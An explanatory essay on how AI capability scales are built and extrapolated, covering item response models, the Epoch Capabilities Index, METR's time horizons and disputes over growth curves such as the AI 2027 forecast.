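A scaling law predicts results from quantities that a developer can count, such as parameters or computing power. Nobody can count an AI system's capability, so an analyst has to infer it from test results. The analyst also has to infer the difficulty of the tests from the same results, because a score of 60% could come from a strong system on a hard test or a weak system on an easy one. Item response models estimate capability and difficulty together. The two best-known scales of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizons, are both built on these models.

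### How item response models work

These models come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one coefficient for each test-taker and one for each question:

probability of a correct answer = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One extra unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two raise it to 88%.

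The model can compare systems that have taken no test in common, as long as other systems link their tests. Suppose system A scores 88% on an easy test, system B scores 50% on a hard one, and system C scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. C's ability is then one unit above the easy test's difficulty and one unit below the hard test's, so the tests are two units apart. A is two units above the easy test and B is level with the hard one, so A and B are equally able.

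This comparison depends entirely on C. If C's developer had trained it on questions like those in the hard test and raised its score there to 50%, the tests would seem only one unit apart. B would then appear one unit weaker than A, although B's results had not changed.

Tests also differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. A common extension of the Rasch model multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope estimated for each test. System C alone would then no longer be enough to link A and B, because each test has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope.

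The analyst has to set the zero point and the unit of such a scale by convention, because the data do not determine them. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index. They treated each benchmark as a single item, because results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks:

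score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each AI system has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale.

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
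| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates systems near its own difficulty better, but WeirdML gives useful information over a wider range.

In the original version, Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs, and there are only about five for each of the 253 free coefficients. They used least squares with a ridge penalty, which most affects coefficients estimated from few scores. The fit uses neither release dates nor computing power, so it doesn't force capability to rise over time.

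The units are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, and on that scale GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's staff profile of Alexander Barry, the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between systems. It keeps the same equation but changes three other things.

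First, the regularisation is more selective. Capabilities and difficulties can take any value in a wide range with no pull towards the centre, but the model pulls slopes towards a typical value. It estimates from the data how much slopes vary. A benchmark with many scores gets a slope determined mostly by those scores, while one with few scores gets a slope close to the typical one.

Second, the noise depends on the score. If a benchmark's results typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, the model assumes they vary by 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%. Each benchmark has its own noise level. Epoch AI also excludes any system with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end reveal little about capability.

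Third, the fit produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients. A model's published capability is the average over these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because their values define the scale. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

Epoch AI lists overlapping intervals for OpenAI's o3 (147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6, from 142.6 to 147.3). The overlap alone does not show how likely it is that o3 is ahead, because some errors, such as a wrong difficulty for a benchmark that both models took, move the two estimates together. With a Bayesian fit, the analyst can estimate that probability from the share of plausible sets of coefficients in which o3 has the higher capability.

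### What its authors tested

Ho and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on the original version, among other checks, and the typical error on a held-out score was about 10 percentage points. If they calculated AIC with the usual least-squares formula, the in-sample squared error was about half the held-out squared error. That gap is large but unsurprising with five scores per coefficient. The cross-validation tests how well the model fills gaps in the table, not how well it would predict a new system's results.

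They also looked for signs that developers were tuning their systems to particular benchmarks. They fitted the scale separately to benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a score and to those for which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress at the average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave a difference that large (the average p-value was 0.22), but with only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

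Another check compared the scale with METR's time horizons. A straight line fitted to some of the systems predicted the logarithm of the others' horizons with an R-squared of 0.85. This supports the broad ordering, but both measures rise with release date, so part of the agreement comes from that shared trend. A test for sudden changes in the rate of progress falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time on average in simulated data that had none.

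The largest errors differ systematically between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Newer systems show similar specialisation. In September 2026, Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on a version fitted only to software engineering benchmarks. The general ranking of two such systems therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are in the table.

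The fitted scale depends even on how the table divides questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any new answers.

### Four skills and a nearly empty table

An obvious remedy for specialisation is to estimate several skills for each system. Researchers did this in 2026, in an extension of the index that also included people as test-takers. Most people solve the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI almost perfectly and score near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of test-takers can match both.

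The extended model gives every test-taker four abilities and every benchmark four weights for how much each ability counts. It multiplies each ability by its weight, adds the results, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and puts the total through a sigmoid. For multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score guessing would produce, such as 25% with four options.

The researchers had scores for only 6% of the pairs of test-taker and benchmark. The average test-taker had about six scores, and the model had to estimate four abilities from them. Repeated runs of the same fit produced two different sets of skills. As with scaling laws, quite different coefficients fit the data about equally well.

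To get a single answer, the researchers added two assumptions. They required certain groups of people to be at least as good as others on every skill, so that an expert could not rank below a skilled generalist, or a committee below one of its members. They also assumed that each new release in a family of AI models would probably improve on the one before, and by more if more time had passed, though the data could override this. The runs still produced different sets of skills with only the first assumption, but when both were used, all ten runs produced the same four, which the researchers named fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering.

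Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic capabilities, which moved the projected dates for AI systems overtaking those groups by months to years. Nobody had run the leading current systems on the benchmarks that most purely define the legacy skill, so the estimates for those systems came mainly from the assumption that new releases improve and are poor evidence that they have.

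The order assumptions improved prediction. The final model's leave-one-out predictive density was about 107 higher than that of the version without them, with an uncertainty of 18, and about 1,000 higher than that of a model with one skill. The second difference is weaker evidence against the original index than its size suggests, because the data included people, and puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, so a single scale was bound to fit badly. The result shows that people and AI systems do not fit on one scale, but not that a comparison among AI systems needs four scales.

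### Whether equal steps are equal gains

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index is linear, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The main objection is that this property comes from the equation rather than from the scores.

On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the sigmoid counts an improvement from 50% to 60% as 0.41 units of capability and one from 85% to 95% as 1.21 units, about three times as much. A straight line would count the two as equal. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and its held-out squared error was 0.0095, compared with 0.0098 for the sigmoid. The scores therefore give almost no reason to prefer one way of measuring gains over the other.

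More generally, an analyst can stretch any part of the capability scale and bend the curves to match without changing any predicted score. Requiring all benchmarks to share one curve shape, apart from shifting and stretching, rules out most such changes. An analyst could test that requirement with enough overlap between benchmarks, but the present table is too sparse for a strict test. There is little reason to expect benchmarks of common sense, coding and advanced mathematics to have curves of exactly the same shape.

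A second gap lies between answering benchmark questions and being capable in the sense people care about. Epoch AI accepts that other quantities need not be linear in the index, and reports that when the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 10-point gain could raise a system's time horizon from 30 minutes to two hours, and the next 10 points could raise it from two hours to eight, adding four times as many minutes as the first gain.

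Taking minutes literally also gives strange results. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 293 and 719 minutes, so this one update was a bigger advance in minutes than all earlier progress combined, though it was only 1.3 doublings. I trust these scales much more to show which of two systems is clearly ahead than to show that one gain was twice another.

### Short tasks and long horizons

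METR's time horizons come from an item response model in which the task difficulties are fixed beforehand. METR sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it, rather than estimating it from the AI systems' results. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring. It gives the scale its unit and makes the result easier to interpret than an index value, but it limits METR to tasks with known human times. Epoch AI, by contrast, can add any benchmark with a score between 0 and 1.

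METR's standard equation assigns a slope to each AI system rather than to each test. Alexander Barry, who now leads the work on the Epoch Capabilities Index, examined this and other choices in a March 2026 note for METR. The slopes caused much of the trouble he found.

The regularisation error that METR corrected that month is one example. It had made the fitted curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. Correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. A shallower curve predicts more failures on tasks below the horizon and more successes on tasks above it. A strong system has far more tasks below its horizon than above, so the curve would predict too few successes overall if the horizon didn't move up. A weak system has more tasks above its horizon, so its horizon moves down to avoid predicting too many successes.

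Failures on easy tasks have the same effect. Barry edited Claude Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and changed nothing else. Although the edited record was strictly better, the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to a little over 0.9.

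The logarithmic penalty explains this result. With a slope of 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon, the curve gives a 1.9% chance of failing a one-minute task. With a slope of 0.93 and a 9-hour horizon, it gives 0.3%. The steeper curve matches the results on longer tasks better, but it incurs a large penalty for every failure on a very short task. Maximum likelihood fitting therefore produced the shallower curve, and METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures could have lowered the curve's predicted success rate.

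A measure of capability should not fall when a system does better. Holding the slope fixed prevents this, because the estimated horizon then depends only on the weighted number of successes and rises with it.

Barry tried several ways of making the fit less sensitive to easy tasks. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5% to allow for occasional careless failures. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, replaced the logarithmic penalty with squared error, or let the data determine the curve's shape. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The 80% horizon moved more, although some readers may treat it as the more cautious figure.

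The effect of errors in the human times depends on the choice of curve. To estimate this effect, Barry added extra noise to the times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6. The figures in the middle column are calculated from the published percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon before adjustment | After adjustment |
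|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Logistic, one shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |

Before the adjustment, the shared slope gives a much lower figure than the others. Afterwards, all four figures are within about an hour of one another. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from noise in the times, which flattens a curve if its slope is free to change. The adjusted values are still rough, because when Barry added about as much noise as the data probably already contain, the effect ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

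### Why one slope predicted best

To compare the curves, METR removed one system's results on one family of tasks, refitted each curve, and predicted the removed results. It repeated this for every system and family. The logistic curve with a single slope for all systems had the lowest squared error and the lowest logarithmic penalty.

Barry had arrived at this curve gradually. The old penalty pulled slopes towards zero for no good reason, so Barry changed it to pull them towards their average. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, until all the slopes were equal.

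Under the rule for when a coefficient is worth estimating, a separate slope helps only if the system's true slope differs from the average by more than the typical error in estimating it. The estimates are noisy because each system's estimated slope depends mostly on its rare failures on short tasks and rare successes on long ones, and repeated attempts at the same task add little information because they usually have the same outcome. The result shows only that the real differences in slope are too small to estimate usefully from this many tasks, not that all systems have the same slope.

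The test may have slightly favoured the shared slope, because when a task family was missing from one system's record, the shared slope could still be estimated partly from other systems' attempts at those tasks. Nguyen and Fithian removed this advantage by dropping whole families from every system's record at once. The shared slope still beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

### A shared curve from human time to difficulty

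Nguyen and Fithian took the shared slope as their baseline in October 2026 and relaxed METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their first model is

log odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t)

where t is the human time, a is the system's ability, and β and f are the same for every system. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces that never falls as tasks get longer. It converts human time into difficulty for AI.

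The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Suppose difficulty rises by only one unit between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but by one unit with each doubling of human time outside that range. A one-unit gain in ability, which would double the horizon elsewhere, would then raise it from 2 to 30 minutes, a factor of 15. A one-unit error in the estimated ability would change the estimated horizon just as much.

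The second model adds two features. It lets each task be harder or easier than its human time suggests, with related tasks tending to deviate together. It also lets repeated attempts by one system at one task agree more often than chance would predict. If attempts were independent, the baseline would imply that about 60% of these sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. The model therefore treats eight attempts at one task as much less evidence than attempts at eight different tasks.

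### What the held-out tests showed

Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the logarithmic penalty, and two penalties that test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For the 80% horizon, the penalty is 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the estimated horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. The two expected penalties are equal exactly where the chance of success is 80%, so placing the horizon too high or too low increases the average penalty. The penalty for the 50% horizon works similarly. They calculated all four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families, giving 12 measures.

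Both models had better point estimates than the baseline on all 12 measures. This is weaker evidence than 12 separate successes would be, because every measure uses the same tasks and mostly the same predictions. For most individual systems, the 95% interval around the improvement includes zero, and the evidence for the new models comes from pooling all the systems. The gain was concentrated in systems with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the time of GPT-4. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the revision changes the chart's older points more than its latest ones.

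The test also held out tasks but not AI systems. The curve helped to predict task families outside the fit, which supports the claim that the flat stretch is a real feature of tasks like METR's. But the test cannot show that the same tasks will be equally hard for future systems.

These results are compatible with Barry's. Separate slopes made predictions worse, while a spline, which is even more flexible, made them better because more observations inform each of its coefficients. Giving 26 systems their own slopes adds 25 coefficients, each of which depends on one system's results. The shared spline adds only a few, and all 26 systems' results help to estimate each one. The spline also corrects a larger error, because the straight line misses the flat stretch for every system whose success rate changes there.

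METR's own attempts support this explanation. Barry had also tried monotone splines, but fitted a separate one to each system, and these did not beat the shared slope, whereas a spline shared by all systems did.

### Abilities that match METR's horizons

The second model gives each AI system an ability and a time horizon, which it obtains by converting the ability into minutes with the curve f. Nguyen and Fithian shifted the abilities by one constant, multiplied them by another, and compared the results with the logarithms of METR's published horizons. The R-squared was 0.996. The abilities matched METR's horizons visibly better than the second model's own horizons did.

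This happens because a system's ability depends on its results across all the tasks. The flat stretch covers a small part of the range, and f is close enough to a straight line over the whole range that both methods give nearly the same abilities. They differ mainly in the last step, where METR converts ability into minutes with a straight line and the new model uses the curve.

We should also expect close agreement because, with a shared slope, estimated ability depends largely on the total number of successes, so two such models will nearly always rank the systems in the same order. The high R-squared is therefore weak evidence that either scale has the right intervals.

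On this reading, METR's chart is a good record of ability on its tasks, but its time labels are slightly wrong, mainly between 2 and 30 minutes. The original figures work almost as well as the curve for judging whether one system outperforms another on METR's suite. The curve is better for understanding what a 10-minute horizon means, though systems with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons have similar success rates at every task length.

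### Fit and representativeness

All of these corrections concern how well a curve describes results on METR's tasks. Lower held-out error cannot show whether those tasks represent the capability that people want to measure, because the held-out families come from the same suite. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly assume that the tasks are representative, that one number per system is enough, and that human time means the same thing across tasks and is measured well. They test only how well human time predicts difficulty and whether equal ratios of time mean the same thing across the range.

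Nguyen and Fithian find that the time humans take on METR's software tasks predicts the tasks' difficulty well overall. But when METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time had little relation to AI systems' success, and other researchers found a weak relation on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A system could still have a meaningful ability on such work, but minutes of human time would be a poor unit for measuring it.

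The two problems also need different remedies. Barry, and Nguyen and Fithian, found and corrected errors of fit using METR's existing data, without running new tasks. Checking whether the suite is representative requires collecting different kinds of tasks. METR's published intervals don't account for how results might change on those tasks, because they cover only other tasks of the same kind as the suite's.

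Longer tasks would raise both problems. The present data don't show whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If the difficulty curve flattened again at two days, a small gain in ability could multiply the measured horizon many times over. If the curve steepened, a large gain might barely increase it.

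## Choosing a curve for AI progress over time

To forecast the time horizons of later AI systems, an analyst has to choose an equation for the trend over time. Several equations match METR's horizons about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years.

### What each equation implies

In these equations, H is the 50% time horizon of the best available system and t is time in years.

- Exponential growth: H = H₀ × 2^(t/T). The horizon doubles every T years, without limit.
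- Faster-than-exponential growth, for example H = H₀ × 2^(t/T + ct²) with c above zero. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the horizon is finite at every date.
- Hyperbolic growth: H = A/(t₁ − t)^q. The doublings shorten so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite at the date t₁.
- S-shaped growth: H = C × sigmoid(k(t − t₀)). Growth is almost exponential at first. It adds the most hours per year at the inflection point t₀, then slows as the horizon approaches a ceiling C.

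All four curves in the table have a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of six months today. The second curve has c = 0.25, the hyperbola becomes infinite in five years, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Curve | A year ago | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 15 min | 4.0 hours | 16 hours | 256 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 18 min | 4.8 hours | 32 hours | 4,096 hours |
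| Hyperbolic | 17 min | 4.7 hours | 34 hours | about 70,000 hours |
| S-shaped | 15 min | 3.9 hours | 14 hours | 73 hours |

METR's intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction, so last year's measurements were too imprecise to tell these curves apart, and next year's would hardly be more useful for this. Four years out, the forecasts range from about two working weeks to 35 working years.

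### METR's straight line

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so its trend for the horizon is exponential. In March 2025 it reported that the horizons of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). The new estimate of the growth rate is 26% higher than the old one.

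The revision came mainly from changes in the horizons of models at the two ends of the line. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the slope partly depends on which tasks are in the suite.

The start date matters even more. The last column of this table counts forward from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025 to a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours).

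| Systems fitted | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold | February 2028 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

If growth had been exponential throughout, the estimated doubling time would vary with the start date only because of noise. Its steady shortening with later start dates suggests that the true trend bends upwards or has a break. However, the later periods contain few systems, and the newest ones are the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate is too wide to tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

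METR defends the exponential because, in its March 2025 comparison, it fitted much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola. METR also rejects the S-curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

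### Four trajectories, one dataset

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) used a Bayesian item response model to compare four curves more formally. Ability could depend on release date through a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. Difficulty in this model rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

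The four versions had nearly identical Brier scores, and their leave-one-out predictive densities differed by at most about 6 points. Their forecasts differed much more. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches each of two horizons, with 95% intervals. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used the longer horizon, 125 years, as a threshold for an AI system that can automate coding.

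| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss calculated each interval as if its curve were correct. An analyst who gave some weight to all four curves would need a much wider interval, with no upper limit on the date. Moss also treated the human times as exact, which makes every interval too narrow. A fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite on a certain date, was even less informative, because the estimate of that date barely differed from the one Moss had assumed before seeing the data.

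The leave-one-out test was unlikely to separate the curves, because it uses later systems to help predict earlier ones. A test on later systems would be more relevant, but a short calculation shows why even that would require a long wait. Suppose 14 systems appear at equal intervals over three years, and their horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling. A quadratic term added to the fit would have a standard error of 0.17 doublings per year squared. Raising the term by one standard error moves the fitted curve by at most 18% within the three years. Four years after the last system, the same change multiplies the forecast by about 35.

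A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the curves would probably fit the early systems badly. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data. Their scores differed by even less, about 3 points, but the full record has a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fits well.

Moss had also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR ignored how much tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, while Moss estimated 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random. People working with METR answered that this variation already makes the slope shallower when a logistic curve is fitted to all tasks, and Moss accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who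 had built a similar model got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had counted errors in the guessed task times as real differences in difficulty. In forecasts that use the straight line, switching from average to random tasks delays the one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months.

### An S-curve and its ceiling

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimates the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. All the horizons were under three hours, so these figures must be in squared minutes, and the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential.

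Measuring error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest systems. If a curve is 20% too high, the squared error is about 1 for GPT-4, whose horizon was then 5.4 minutes, and about 1,200 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. In logarithms, the two misses count equally. When error is measured in minutes, a 71-minute miss on one system would account for the exponential's entire error.

The comparison also favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise error in minutes, while METR had fitted the exponential to minimise error in logarithms. The S-curve has three coefficients and the exponential has two, and both errors are in-sample. Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they still consider continued exponential growth plausible.

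Their curve predicts a ceiling on the horizon, which later measurements can test. At the inflection point, 6 June 2025, sigmoid(0) is one half, so the ceiling is twice the horizon at that date. The systems released just before and after it were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109. The curve's value there should therefore be around 100 minutes, and the ceiling about 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

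Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, already had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, though the lower end of its interval was 110 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the month the paper appeared, was about 12 hours, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May. The later figures come from the larger set of tasks, which raised some horizons. But even if the ceiling rose by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it would be only about five hours, which is near the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval and less than a third of the Mythos figure.

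These measurements refute a ceiling of three or even five hours on METR's tasks, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling can still match them. On a logistic S-curve with ceiling C, the growth rate at horizon H is the initial rate times (1 − H/C). If the ceiling were 1,000 hours and the best system had reached 16 hours, growth would have slowed by only 1.6%. That would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to 133 days, a much smaller change than the 34-day shift caused by METR's change of tasks alone.

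Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which the horizon is the product of two parts: the ability of the base model and a boost from training it to reason. Each part follows its own S-curve. They put the first inflection in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. They also proved that a product of several staggered S-curves grows exponentially before the first inflection, then more and more slowly as each part levels off, and finally stops. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning arrived just as improvement in base models was slowing, and it will continue only if another breakthrough follows.

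The fitted version gave nearly the same forecasts as METR's original exponential until July 2026, and both were too low. A seven-month doubling from 173 minutes in November 2025 reaches about six hours by the following July, well short of the Mythos figure in May. This doesn't refute the underlying idea, because a new technology could always have arrived in time to keep growth going. But the forecast then depends on when breakthroughs arrive, and a curve fitted to past horizons contains little information about that.

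### A hyperbola fitted on a different scale

The scale of measurement had already misled a forecaster in 2025. Soon after METR measured GPT-5, the forecaster fitted hyperbolas to METR's time horizons and reported that they matched far better than an exponential. On these curves, the horizon would become infinite on 6 November 2025 for q = 1, in May 2026 for q = 2 and in November 2026 for q = 3.

A reader checked the program and found that it fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms. It then scored every curve on the original scale, where the exponential was bound to do badly. When the reader fitted both to the horizons, the exponential's total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, about half the 0.209 of the hyperbola with q = 2. When fitted to the logarithms, the hyperbola did much worse than the exponential. The forecaster accepted the correction.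 When the first predicted date later passed, the best measured horizon was about three hours.

Changing the scale of the fit had reduced the exponential's error twelvefold, which happens to be the ratio between the two errors that Ge and colleagues reported. Their S-curve might still keep some of its advantage in a fair comparison, because the leading horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were 56, 94, 109, 138 and 173 minutes, which is closer to a straight line than to an exponential. But we can't tell from the published errors how much it would keep.

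A logarithmic scale is usually better here because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. Fitting in minutes gives a ten-minute error the same weight whether a system's horizon is five minutes or three hours. But a logarithmic scale also gives GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, as much influence as a current system. An analyst can avoid this by leaving out the oldest systems, though the result then again depends on the start date.

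The reader who corrected the hyperbola also tried two other curves. A double exponential had almost the same error as the exponential but grew much faster afterwards, and an S-curve had a lower error but grew much more slowly. The reader concluded that an exponential was reasonable for short forecasts and that longer forecasts required a good understanding of the causes.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

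In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. A supporting model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. One version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon until it reached a threshold the forecasters had chosen. They gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

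With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 months, the third 3.6, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months. Solving for n and starting from 15 minutes gives

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

where t is in months. This is a hyperbola with q = 6.6, and it becomes infinite after 45 months.

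In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. The date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the 10% figure, so changing the starting horizon or the threshold cannot delay the arrival of a superhuman coder past that date. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date in the simulation was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had allowed for uncertainty in many inputs, but not in the 10% figure.

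titotal also asked what would cause such growth. Late in the curve, the horizon rises from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. Computing power, training data and staff would hardly change in that time, and the model accounts separately for AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters had argued that a two-month task needs few skills that a one-month task does not, whereas the step from one day to two days is harder. titotal doubted that this holds for AI systems, which have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from.

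titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three coefficients, to METR's record of time horizons. The two matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached a horizon of a few months and the other an infinite horizon. The curves used in the forecast fitted the past data less well than either.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's main forecasters, and a colleague replied to titotal. They accepted several corrections, including that a widely shared graph did not represent the model's typical output, and paid titotal $500. But they defended their choice of curve. They thought acceleration was most plausible at very long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems easier than going from one day to ten. An updated version let the acceleration begin later and treated the 10% as uncertain. Its median dates for superhuman coders were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, but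 it still gave a 25–40% chance that they would arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland estimated that without any built-in acceleration the chance would be much lower, though still above 10%.

The two sides also disagreed about an S-curve for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The forecasters fixed the ceiling at a score of 2.0, above their estimate of 1.5 for the best human. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, it was barely above the current AI score. Lifland rightly objected that this fit makes no sense, because people had already shown that higher scores were possible with reference solutions that score 1.0. But that evidence cannot establish a ceiling of 2.0, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never have reached the target.

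Later measurements do not settle the argument over the horizon curve. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, the accelerating curve gives roughly 100 minutes a year later, a steady 4.5-month doubling gives about 90, and a seven-month doubling gives about 50. METR measured a little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, but reasonable changes to the method could double that figure. The accelerating curve and the 4.5-month doubling are too close to separate after one year, but they would differ by a factor of about 150 after three.

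The forecasts look worse on real work. Naam reports that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time on the company's own research grew far more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Those tasks are messier than METR's, so this is mainly evidence against applying the curve to everyday research.

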